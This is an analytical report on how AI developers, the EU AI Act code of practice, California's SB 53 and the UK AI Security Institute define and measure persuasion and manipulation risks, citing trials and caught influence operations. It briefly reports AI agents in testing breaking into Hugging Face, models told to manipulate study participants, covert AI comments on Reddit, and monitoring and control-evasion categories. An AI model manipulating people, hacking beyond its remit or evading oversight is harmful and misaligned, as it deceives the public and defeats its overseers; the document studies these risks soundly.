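OpenAI keeps the *Preparedness Framework* alongside the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. The older document covers what OpenAI considers the most serious risks and has its own definitions of catastrophe. Two events in 2026 challenged it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI found it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra.

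On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter safeguards and called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) both described this as a rewrite, though OpenAI promised more vaguely that it "will evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release.

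The record since then suggests the rewrite was still unfinished months later. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, and linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the announcement of April 2025. Four weeks later, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for its new training practices. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release. No rewritten *Preparedness Framework* had come to light by early December 2026, though OpenAI may be preparing one.

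Version 2 is therefore the latest known text, and it still tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Some press accounts list other categories. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, included "harmful persuasion" among the framework's high-risk areas sixteen months after OpenAI removed it. The article gives only the publication date of the 2023 version, which may explain the mistake. The old persuasion category is also easy to confuse with the harmful manipulation in the 2026 document.

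The planned changes concern how OpenAI watches and contains its models. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and it conceded that this left out some training and testing in which models used tools. Hacking was already a tracked category, so the gap was in where OpenAI looked for it. The August announcement does not address persuasion or the search for unlisted harms. The team originally responsible for that search may also be gone. According to a machine-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that August and gave its duties to other groups.

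Astra also gives some idea of what changes when a category is on the list. When OpenAI suspected, but was not yet certain, that the model had reached the Critical cyber threshold, it paused much of the research involving Astra until the work met stricter security standards. It also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools, and estimated that this took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Persuasion has no threshold, so Astra's skill at it cannot trigger the same precautions, however great that skill is.

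## Google DeepMind's test for harmful manipulation, and what persuasion trials show

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its rules, Google DeepMind added the closely related category of harmful manipulation to its own. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, beside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The company has since published experiments on more than 10,000 people, which makes the category a good case for judging whether anyone can measure such a danger.

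### The wording of the level

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum capability that would give a model a foreseeable path to causing severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" when it is manipulative enough "to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must occur over the course of people's interactions with the model, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

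"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, which protects the level against risk creep in the same way as Meta's 2026 criterion. Google DeepMind loses some of this protection when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a level. It may then take into account that competitors' models are just as capable and have few safeguards, so its own release would add little risk. Version 3.0 does not quantify "severe".

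The requirement that the change come from interactions with the model matters more for influence operations. The definition covers a model that persuades an undecided voter in a private chat, but it does not clearly cover one that writes ten thousand posts for fake accounts to publish, even though the Internet Research Agency paid its staff to do that work.

The company calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is "nascent", and it warns that it may change the level substantially. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the addition as an application of the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people, and did not cite any incident as the reason. The label has limited practical effect, because a model that reached the level would still need safeguards and a reviewed safety case, a written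 argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company released it. Version 3.0 of the framework also called its levels for misalignment (models that work against human control) exploratory, but it set no rule about what risk the company would accept at those levels.

Google DeepMind also accepts two of the usual reasons for leaving manipulation out, that the harm would develop more slowly than in other domains and that society can defend itself. It therefore settled on security level 2, on a scale borrowed from RAND, for protecting a model capable of harmful manipulation against theft, compared with level 4 for a model that could replace the company's AI researchers. This treatment is more consistent than OpenAI's, because it gives a slow harm with some remedies a lighter precaution and keeps it on the list.

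Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, kept the wording and label for harmful manipulation. It raised the recommended security to "2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and did the same for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harms, with one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation, but none for manipulation. A model could therefore become much better at manipulating people without crossing any published threshold until it reached the severe one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new levels but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. In July 2026 version 3.1 was still the newest on the company's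 *Frontier Safety* page.

### Nine studies in three countries

The fullest test of the category appeared in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reported nine online studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. Each study covered one of three fields (public policy, finance or health) in one of three countries. There were 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

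They treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers evidence that a person can examine, while manipulation gets round the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance then put each person in one of three groups:

- The comparison group turned over six cards with arguments that all favoured the same side.
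- A second group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.
- A third group chatted with a model that had the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.

Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again, and the researchers asked them to act on it. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition or donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real $1 bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants this at the end.

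The table gives two of the four outcomes. "Switched sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side that the cards or the model favoured. The percentages are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Field | Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
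| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. On public policy, 232 people switched sides after talking to the model with a hidden goal and 276 did not, so the odds of switching were 0.84. With the cards, 174 switched and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.43 to 2.35). A ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation worked no better than the cards.

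The cards are one-sided too, so the comparison shows only what a conversation adds to them, and the total effect of either could be larger. The model added a great deal in finance, less in public policy and almost nothing in health. Talking to it made people more likely to sign a policy petition (39 or 40 per cent did, against 34 per cent with the cards), but the small difference in donations could be due to chance. The model significantly changed what people did with their money only in finance.

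The health result depended heavily on what the model was compared with, and a weaker set of cards would have made the same model look more dangerous. The researchers had written the health cards as reviews by ordinary users, and these worked unusually well. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

Results from one country did not carry over to another either. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to sign up or pay in the policy and health studies, though fewer had strengthened their opinions. A developer that tested only in Britain could badly misjudge the effect on Indian voters.

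### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

The study measured both efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, and propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques. To measure propensity, the researchers looked for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt the news or the institutions around them. Another language model read the policy conversations and marked each use of these techniques.

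The model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the model given only a hidden goal. On public policy, however, the two versions changed minds about equally often. Some techniques may backfire, since appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Speaking ill of an out-group and casting doubt on people's usual sources of information were associated with more. An attack on public discourse would use those last two techniques, which is a reason to investigate them, but the evidence so far is only correlational, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

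The counting is not very reliable. The judging model was right 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on difficult ones. The human raters agreed no better with one another. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between experts and the judging model was 0.15, and agreement between experts and laypeople was slightly below zero.

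### What the company concluded

Four months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had found that the model had not reached the manipulation level. The finding was based on tests with 610 people in Britain. The model outperformed the cards used for comparison on most measures but did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model, but there was no sign that these worked better. The company wrote that the results "did not near alert thresholds", the scores that would prompt a closer assessment, but the report's section on manipulation does not give those scores.

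A sample of 610 is too small to detect modest progress between models. Even if each model had talked to 421 people, the total number who talked to an AI, and about half had changed their minds, chance could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points between models. Several small improvements in a row could each be mistaken for no change. The company also compares every new model with the same cards, which helps guard against this.

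Asked what Google was doing to limit the danger, a representative said the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests, some with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Tests only measure the danger, whereas a model's refusal to manipulate people reduces the harm it does, even if it is good at manipulation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, examines whether models refuse. In August 2025, leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always complied when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or controversial opinions, but complied less often when the subject was plainly harmful. In a later round, the OpenAI and Anthropic models had improved and Google's had got worse.

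### Whether this answers the objection

OpenAI requires that a test closely track the potential for severe harm, and the March study partly meets that requirement. It compared real people's choices with those of a randomly assigned comparison group, whereas OpenAI's biological tests consist only of questions put to a model. The study shows that AI persuasion can be measured.

But the study measures persuasion better than manipulation. The efficacy score counts every change of mind, whatever caused it. On public policy, the model told not to deceive did about as well as the one told to manipulate. Counting only dishonest persuasion would miss part of the threat, because a foreign intelligence service could win the same votes with accurate but one-sided arguments. However, a test that counts all persuasion also covers ordinary campaigning.

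The larger gap in the evidence is between changing people's minds and causing severe harm. Google DeepMind's risk modelling covers harms up to "democratic degradation", but it concentrates on fields where its own experts thought severe harm was least unlikely, and no published calculation links an odds ratio to a number of victims or a damaged election. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one person talking to one model, which only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or societies, and that they did not test models as tools for producing content for influence campaigns. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the materials a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but adds in a note that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

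These gaps justify the word "exploratory", but biological tests have a similar gap and OpenAI still tracks biology.

### Chatbots against professional persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found in their first studies that AI changed attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations, shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI's effect was 5.9 points larger (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

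In the last study, people could give away some of a £1 bonus. The AI raised giving by 21.3 pence, 14.7 pence more than professional canvassers did, making it about three times as effective. This weakens the common objection that a chatbot can change what people say in a survey but not what they do. However, the nineteen canvassers all came from one firm, and they had to work in text, without the help of a friendly face or voice.

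In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Making the model larger or giving it personal details about its audience had less effect. The models persuaded mainly by including a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Because developers and users can add such training after a model's release, a test of the original model may underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

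Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), ran trials before three elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the usual effect of political advertisements. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shifts among opposing voters were around 10 points.

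### From a paid study to an election

Some of the persuasive effect wears off. In OpenAI's 2024 voice tests, described above, almost none was left after a week. When Hackenburg's 2025 team retested participants after a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. The best counterexample is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later. The effect of evidence against a false belief may last longer than the effect of arguments for a candidate.

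Reaching people is probably a bigger obstacle. Participants in these trials are paid to read to the end. Google DeepMind's participants could not leave the browser window, so they could not look anything up, and nobody argued the other side. In an election, people ignore strangers' messages, and both parties try to persuade them at once. In 2018, political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the effect on vote choice in general elections was zero.

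Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for reach in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning. But they judged conventional methods much easier to expand, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a political chatbot.

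A hypothetical example shows how quickly the effect shrinks. Suppose a campaign writes to 10 million voters and one in ten holds a full conversation. If 3 per cent of those change their vote, the campaign gains 30,000 votes. If 40 per cent of the effect survives until election day a month later, 12,000 remain. That would not have reversed Trump's combined margin of about 78,000 in the three decisive states of 2016, but it is more than twenty times George W. Bush's official margin of 537 in Florida in 2000. The result depends heavily on the share of contacted voters who hold a full conversation, which no laboratory trial measures.

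Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion in public by having AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum from which OpenAI took its test material. They did not tell the forum's members, and some accounts claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed members' minds three to six times as often as human comments did. After an outcry, the researchers did not publish the paper, so the figure has not been peer reviewed, and people visit the forum to have their views challenged. But its readers were unpaid and could check any claim, and none of them noticed in time to stop the experiment.

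### Operations that investigators have caught

Documented cases look different from the trials. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operator had used its Claude models to run more than 100 invented personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. In June 2025 OpenAI described campaigns it traced to China, Russia, Iran and the Philippines. In the Philippines, a marketing firm mass-produced comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Most of the campaigns attracted little genuine engagement.

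In February 2026 OpenAI described an account it linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The case shows a limit of the monitoring OpenAI prefers, since the company could close the account but could not stop the operation.

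Independent work gives a better idea of what AI adds. Wack and colleagues, in *Generative propaganda* (2025), studied DCWeekly, a website tied to a Russian campaign that began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. The site then published more than twice as many articles a day, and survey respondents found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. In this case, the marginal risk came from AI reducing the work needed to produce propaganda, without improving its quality.

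Another approach is to plant stories where chatbots will pick them up. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on claims spread by the pro-Russian Pravda network and found that the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. A later academic audit in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a rate of about 5 per cent and attributed most of those cases to a shortage of reliable sources on the questions asked. Neither approach requires a manipulative model, so Google DeepMind's level would not cover them.

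These reports probably understate the problem, because an operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers does not appear in any developer's logs, and investigators find careless campaigns more easily than careful ones. But most of the operations they have caught used AI for mass posting, the method that had little measurable effect on Twitter users in 2016. The trials show that long private conversations work much better, and there is little public evidence so far of an influence operation that relies on them.

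Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, suggest that some operators want to move in that direction. The documents, which researchers at Vanderbilt University described in August 2025, cover a system for building realistic personas that adapt to individual targets, and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied the account, and the researchers had no proof that anyone had used the system against Americans.

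The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national vote in the United States since those documents came to light. The most visible AI deception before the vote was domestic and open. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a fabricated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had given to a print reporter, with a small label saying it was made by AI. A covert foreign campaign would take longer to confirm. Facebook took ten months after the 2016 vote to disclose the Internet Research Agency's advertisements, and the FBI's task force on foreign influence no longer exists. If few cases from 2026 come to light, the reason could be weak detection or a lack of attacks.

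## Lists written by governments: the European code, California's law and the UK institute

Each company chose its own list of risks, so OpenAI could drop persuasion from its rules and Google DeepMind could add manipulation. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to make part of that choice by defining in law which risks a developer must assess.

### The European definition of systemic risk

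The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a group that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk meets three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
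- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Harm to society as a whole could include a city's residents losing trust in their water utility. Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act, makes this reading more plausible because its examples include negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content.

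The first condition is the restrictive one. The propaganda website DCWeekly used a model to publish twice as many articles, but old and cheap models can write adequate propaganda, so this harm is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. If an intelligence service's chatbots talked privately to undecided voters for three months, that harm may qualify, if better models are better at sustained persuasion. The definition is therefore more likely to cover some cognitive attacks than others because of their technique, regardless of which do more damage. The standard also changes as models improve. A persuasive skill that was exceptional in 2025 will be ordinary in a few years, and on a strict reading it will then stop being high-impact, even if it does as much harm as before.

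### How the list changed between drafts

The Act leaves open how a company should assess these risks. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, therefore brought in independent experts to write a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The experts published three drafts and a final text, and the list of risks changed several times.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
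|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as loss of human oversight | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
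| Discrimination | Listed | Listed, if large-scale and illegal | Optional | An example to consider |

The November draft described manipulation most broadly. It covered large-scale disinformation, loss of trust in the media and "oversimplification of knowledge", according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

The four risks that stayed in every draft correspond closely to the four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Hugging Face had already complained about this kind of borrowing in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the November draft. The company suggested that the drafters had picked risks that large developers already covered, because those developers would be more willing to accept them. It thought the list overlooked the most likely source of harm, careless use of AI on a huge scale, such as faulty AI-written code that causes a worldwide outage. It also argued that persuasion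 depends too much on context for anyone to test or prevent it at the model level. Hugging Face's account of where the list came from is plausible, though the company had an interest in the outcome, since many small developers of open models use its site and would struggle to pay for the tests.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, gave the reasons for the selection. Besides the legal definition, the drafters considered whether a harm would be fast, hard to reverse or likely to set off others, and whether a few people could cause it. They added three practical considerations:

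- Major international frameworks, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, already recognise the risk.
- The company that provides the model can assess it in a meaningful way.
- Earlier work by a company or by scientists has shown that people can assess at least some aspects of it.

The practical considerations make the list easier to defend, but they also carry over the omissions of earlier lists. A harm that no international body had recognised and no laboratory had tested would have had little chance of inclusion. Manipulation made the list partly because others had already worked on it, and OpenAI was publishing persuasion ratings at the time.

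The December wording came very close to naming an attack on public discourse as a risk. It covered large-scale election interference and coordinated campaigns "leading to harmful distortions of public discourse, knowledge and behaviour". MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised this entry because it would give the company wide discretion to decide whether election manipulation had met the threshold. The AI Office noted that the list might belong in official guidelines, since "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for companies that do not sign the code.

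### The dispute over the March 2025 draft

In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination and risks to privacy and other fundamental rights to an optional list. They said they now read the Act as covering only risks that arise from high-impact capabilities, and that the rest were better handled under other laws, including data protection law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms.

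The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) rejected both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Under the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, so a familiar harm can become systemic when one model underlies thousands of products. Harm to rights can also grow with capability. CDT cited research in which larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, although they understood the dialect better. As for other laws, the DSA's duty to assess risks applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model developers run neither.

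CDT also made an objection that applies to any list. The draft required independent assessors to examine only the risks that the company had identified, so nobody had to look for risks the company had missed. A joint letter from civil society groups, also published by CDT (2025), repeated the point and cited a press report of "great concern" among EU legislators.

Hugging Face wanted the opposite change. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the March draft, it accepted cyber offence as a concrete, measurable risk and asked the drafters to move the other three risks to the optional list, at least until the next review. On manipulation, it argued that there was no convincing evidence that more capable models played a major role in misinformation on platforms. It also noted that each developer could decide for itself what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, and might have commercial reasons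 to define them narrowly. The trials published since then weaken the argument about evidence by showing that chatbots can out-persuade professionals. They do much less to rebut its point about platforms, where most of the operations investigators have caught attracted little attention.

The drafters could have removed manipulation for the same reasons they demoted discrimination. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and civic discourse, and Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. It is also not obvious that persuasion depends more on advanced capabilities than bias does. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did.

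The most likely reason for treating manipulation and discrimination differently is that manipulation, like weapons and hacking, usually involves an adversary, whereas discrimination typically results from ordinary use. This is only a partial explanation, since loss of control needs no adversary either. OpenAI's example can't fully explain the difference, because the company removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and the European code still kept manipulation three months later.

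### What a company that signs must do

The final text, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), appeared on 10 July 2025. They call the four remaining risks "specified systemic risks", and every company that signs must assess them for each of its models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. For each risk, including harmful manipulation, the company must write scenarios in which the harm occurs, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, trace the pathways to harm, estimate their probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release.

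A company that signs the code must also define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It may use another criterion for a risk that does not suit tiers, but not for any of the four named risks. Manipulation is one of those four, so the company can't set it aside because it is hard to measure, whereas OpenAI's five criteria allow that.

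Speed and permanence also matter less here than in the companies' own rules. Meta and OpenAI require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Samwald and colleagues treat high velocity and difficulty of reversal as "contributing characteristics", which make a risk more likely to be systemic but are not required. A slow campaign against public trust is therefore not excluded for being slow. Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

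The drafters define harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The reference to decision-makers is new, and the definition would now cover a chatbot that misleads a single finance minister. The drafters no longer name public discourse or election interference, although they still mention harm to democratic processes. The change makes the category easier to test, because researchers can measure persuasion in a conversation but have no comparable test for the condition of a public debate. It also lets a company satisfy the wording without studying how a campaign affects people who argue with one another.

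For risks outside the four, the company must compile its own list under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples that it must draw on, including freedom of expression, public mental health, democratic processes, discrimination and the concentration of power, whereas the list of March 2025 was optional. But the company then decides which of these risks meet the legal definition, and it can drop a harm that doesn't seem specific to advanced capabilities. It must describe this process in a report to the AI Office, so the regulator should be able to tell whether the company excluded a harm for a reason or overlooked it, even when the public can't.

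One shortcut could weaken the assessment of manipulation in particular. A company may skip outside evaluation for a given risk if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be one already on the market before July 2025. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must not raise any materially different scenario. Persuasion has no settled light benchmark, and a small trial can easily miss modest progress. Samwald and colleagues tell companies to allow a wide safety margin for such uncertainty but don't say how wide.

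### Enforcement since August 2026

The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the Act's binding duties, and the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as adequate for that purpose. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

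No fine or formal case over harmful manipulation has become public since then. OpenAI signed the code, yet its compliance document of May 2026 sets no tiers for manipulation. That looks like a breach of the rule on named risks, unless OpenAI has given the AI Office something it has not published. It may have, because companies that sign must give the Office an unredacted copy of their framework. The Office's exchanges with companies are also mostly confidential, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that it is not interested in manipulation.

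Officials seem interested in the method that OpenAI prefers for manipulation. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office and the companies that have signed the code discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessment. The Office presented such information as a possible complement to testing before release, not as a better alternative.

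Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, but it must still show in some other way that it has dealt with systemic risks as the Act defines them. Its framework contains no outcome concerning political persuasion, so an inquiry into Meta would show whether the Commission thinks the Act itself covers manipulation or only the code does.

The Commission's public statements have emphasised other dangers. Its announcement of the code, as quoted by the security association ASIS International, gave chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as examples of systemic risk. The Commission has been more active on elections under the DSA. In December 2024 it opened formal proceedings against TikTok over the platform's handling of risks to the Romanian presidential election. The DSA lets officials examine how a campaign reached voters, but it doesn't let them assess how persuasive a model is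 before release.

### Fifty deaths from a single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The law defines catastrophic risk by both the damage done and how it is caused.

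The damage must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from a single incident to which the model materially contributes. In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- Give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
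- Evade the control of its developer or user.

In the earlier example, a foreign intelligence service convinces a city's residents that their water utility is lying to them. If the water later became contaminated and 60 people died because they ignored the genuine warning, the number of deaths would be high enough. The service could dispute whether this was a single incident, since the persuasion took months, although all the deaths came from one contamination. But the campaign would not meet the requirement about means, however many people died, because the model wrote messages on human instructions, and lying to people about their water is not a weapon, a cyberattack or any of the four crimes. An influence operation that provoked a riot would be excluded for the same reason.

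California's law covers deception used to get money, because it counts theft by false pretences as theft. An AI system that ran an investment fraud on its own could qualify if it took more than a billion dollars in what counted as one incident.

There is a good case for the narrow definition. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and companies should be able to tell in advance what the law covers. If it extended to damage to public trust, state lawyers would have to decide which political messages were catastrophic, and courts would probably object. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them because it violated the constitutional protection of free speech. The risk of a similar ruling may explain why legislators left out this kind of harm, but they did not give that reason in the Act.

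The law also schedules no review of what counts as a catastrophe. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only those that determine which models and developers it covers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes little difference here. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, and required either a weapon or a crime committed without meaningful human intervention. Later amendments matched the definition to California's. The water campaign meets neither version's definition. A company could therefore comply with both state laws without testing a model's power to persuade. OpenAI's compliance document covers manipulation because the document also has to satisfy the European rules.

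### The British institute

Britain has no comparable law. Its most influential list comes from a research body, the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 to test advanced models. The institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release. Its founding paper set out four subjects: capabilities that could be used for harm as well as good, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Effects on society included manipulation and persuasion, threats to democracy, biased outputs and privacy.

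On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". A month later the European drafters also demoted discrimination, and both lists kept persuasion.

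Britain's reason for keeping persuasion is easier to see. Kyle said the renewed focus would protect citizens from people who might use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". A foreign influence operation fits that description as well as a cyberattack does. The institute's May 2025 research agenda has a strand called "human influence", and institute researchers helped run the trials in which chatbots out-persuaded professional canvassers.

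The institute can do this work without deciding which opinions should circulate, because it measures how far a conversation changes people's views. Some of its findings are reassuring. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, conversations with AI made people's beliefs about political facts more accurate by about as much as searching the internet did. The chatbots were not instructed to persuade anyone, so the result applies to ordinary use, not to influence operations.

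A research body can keep a harm on its list without a severity threshold, a legal definition or an agreed tier, so it can study persuasion for years before anyone works out how much is too much. But its findings are not binding. The Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2020 that no British organisation took responsibility for defending democratic debate. The institute has since begun measuring AI persuasion, but it has not taken on that defence. If it found that a new model could persuade voters far better than any person, it could warn the developer and ministers, but no British law would require the company to hold the model back.

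## Checking the lists against a catalogue of risks and 272 experts

One way to look for blind spots in companies' and governments' lists is to compare them with a longer list that others compiled for another purpose. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) assembled probably the most comprehensive such list for AI, *The AI Risk Repository*, and have kept adding to it.

### Building the catalogue

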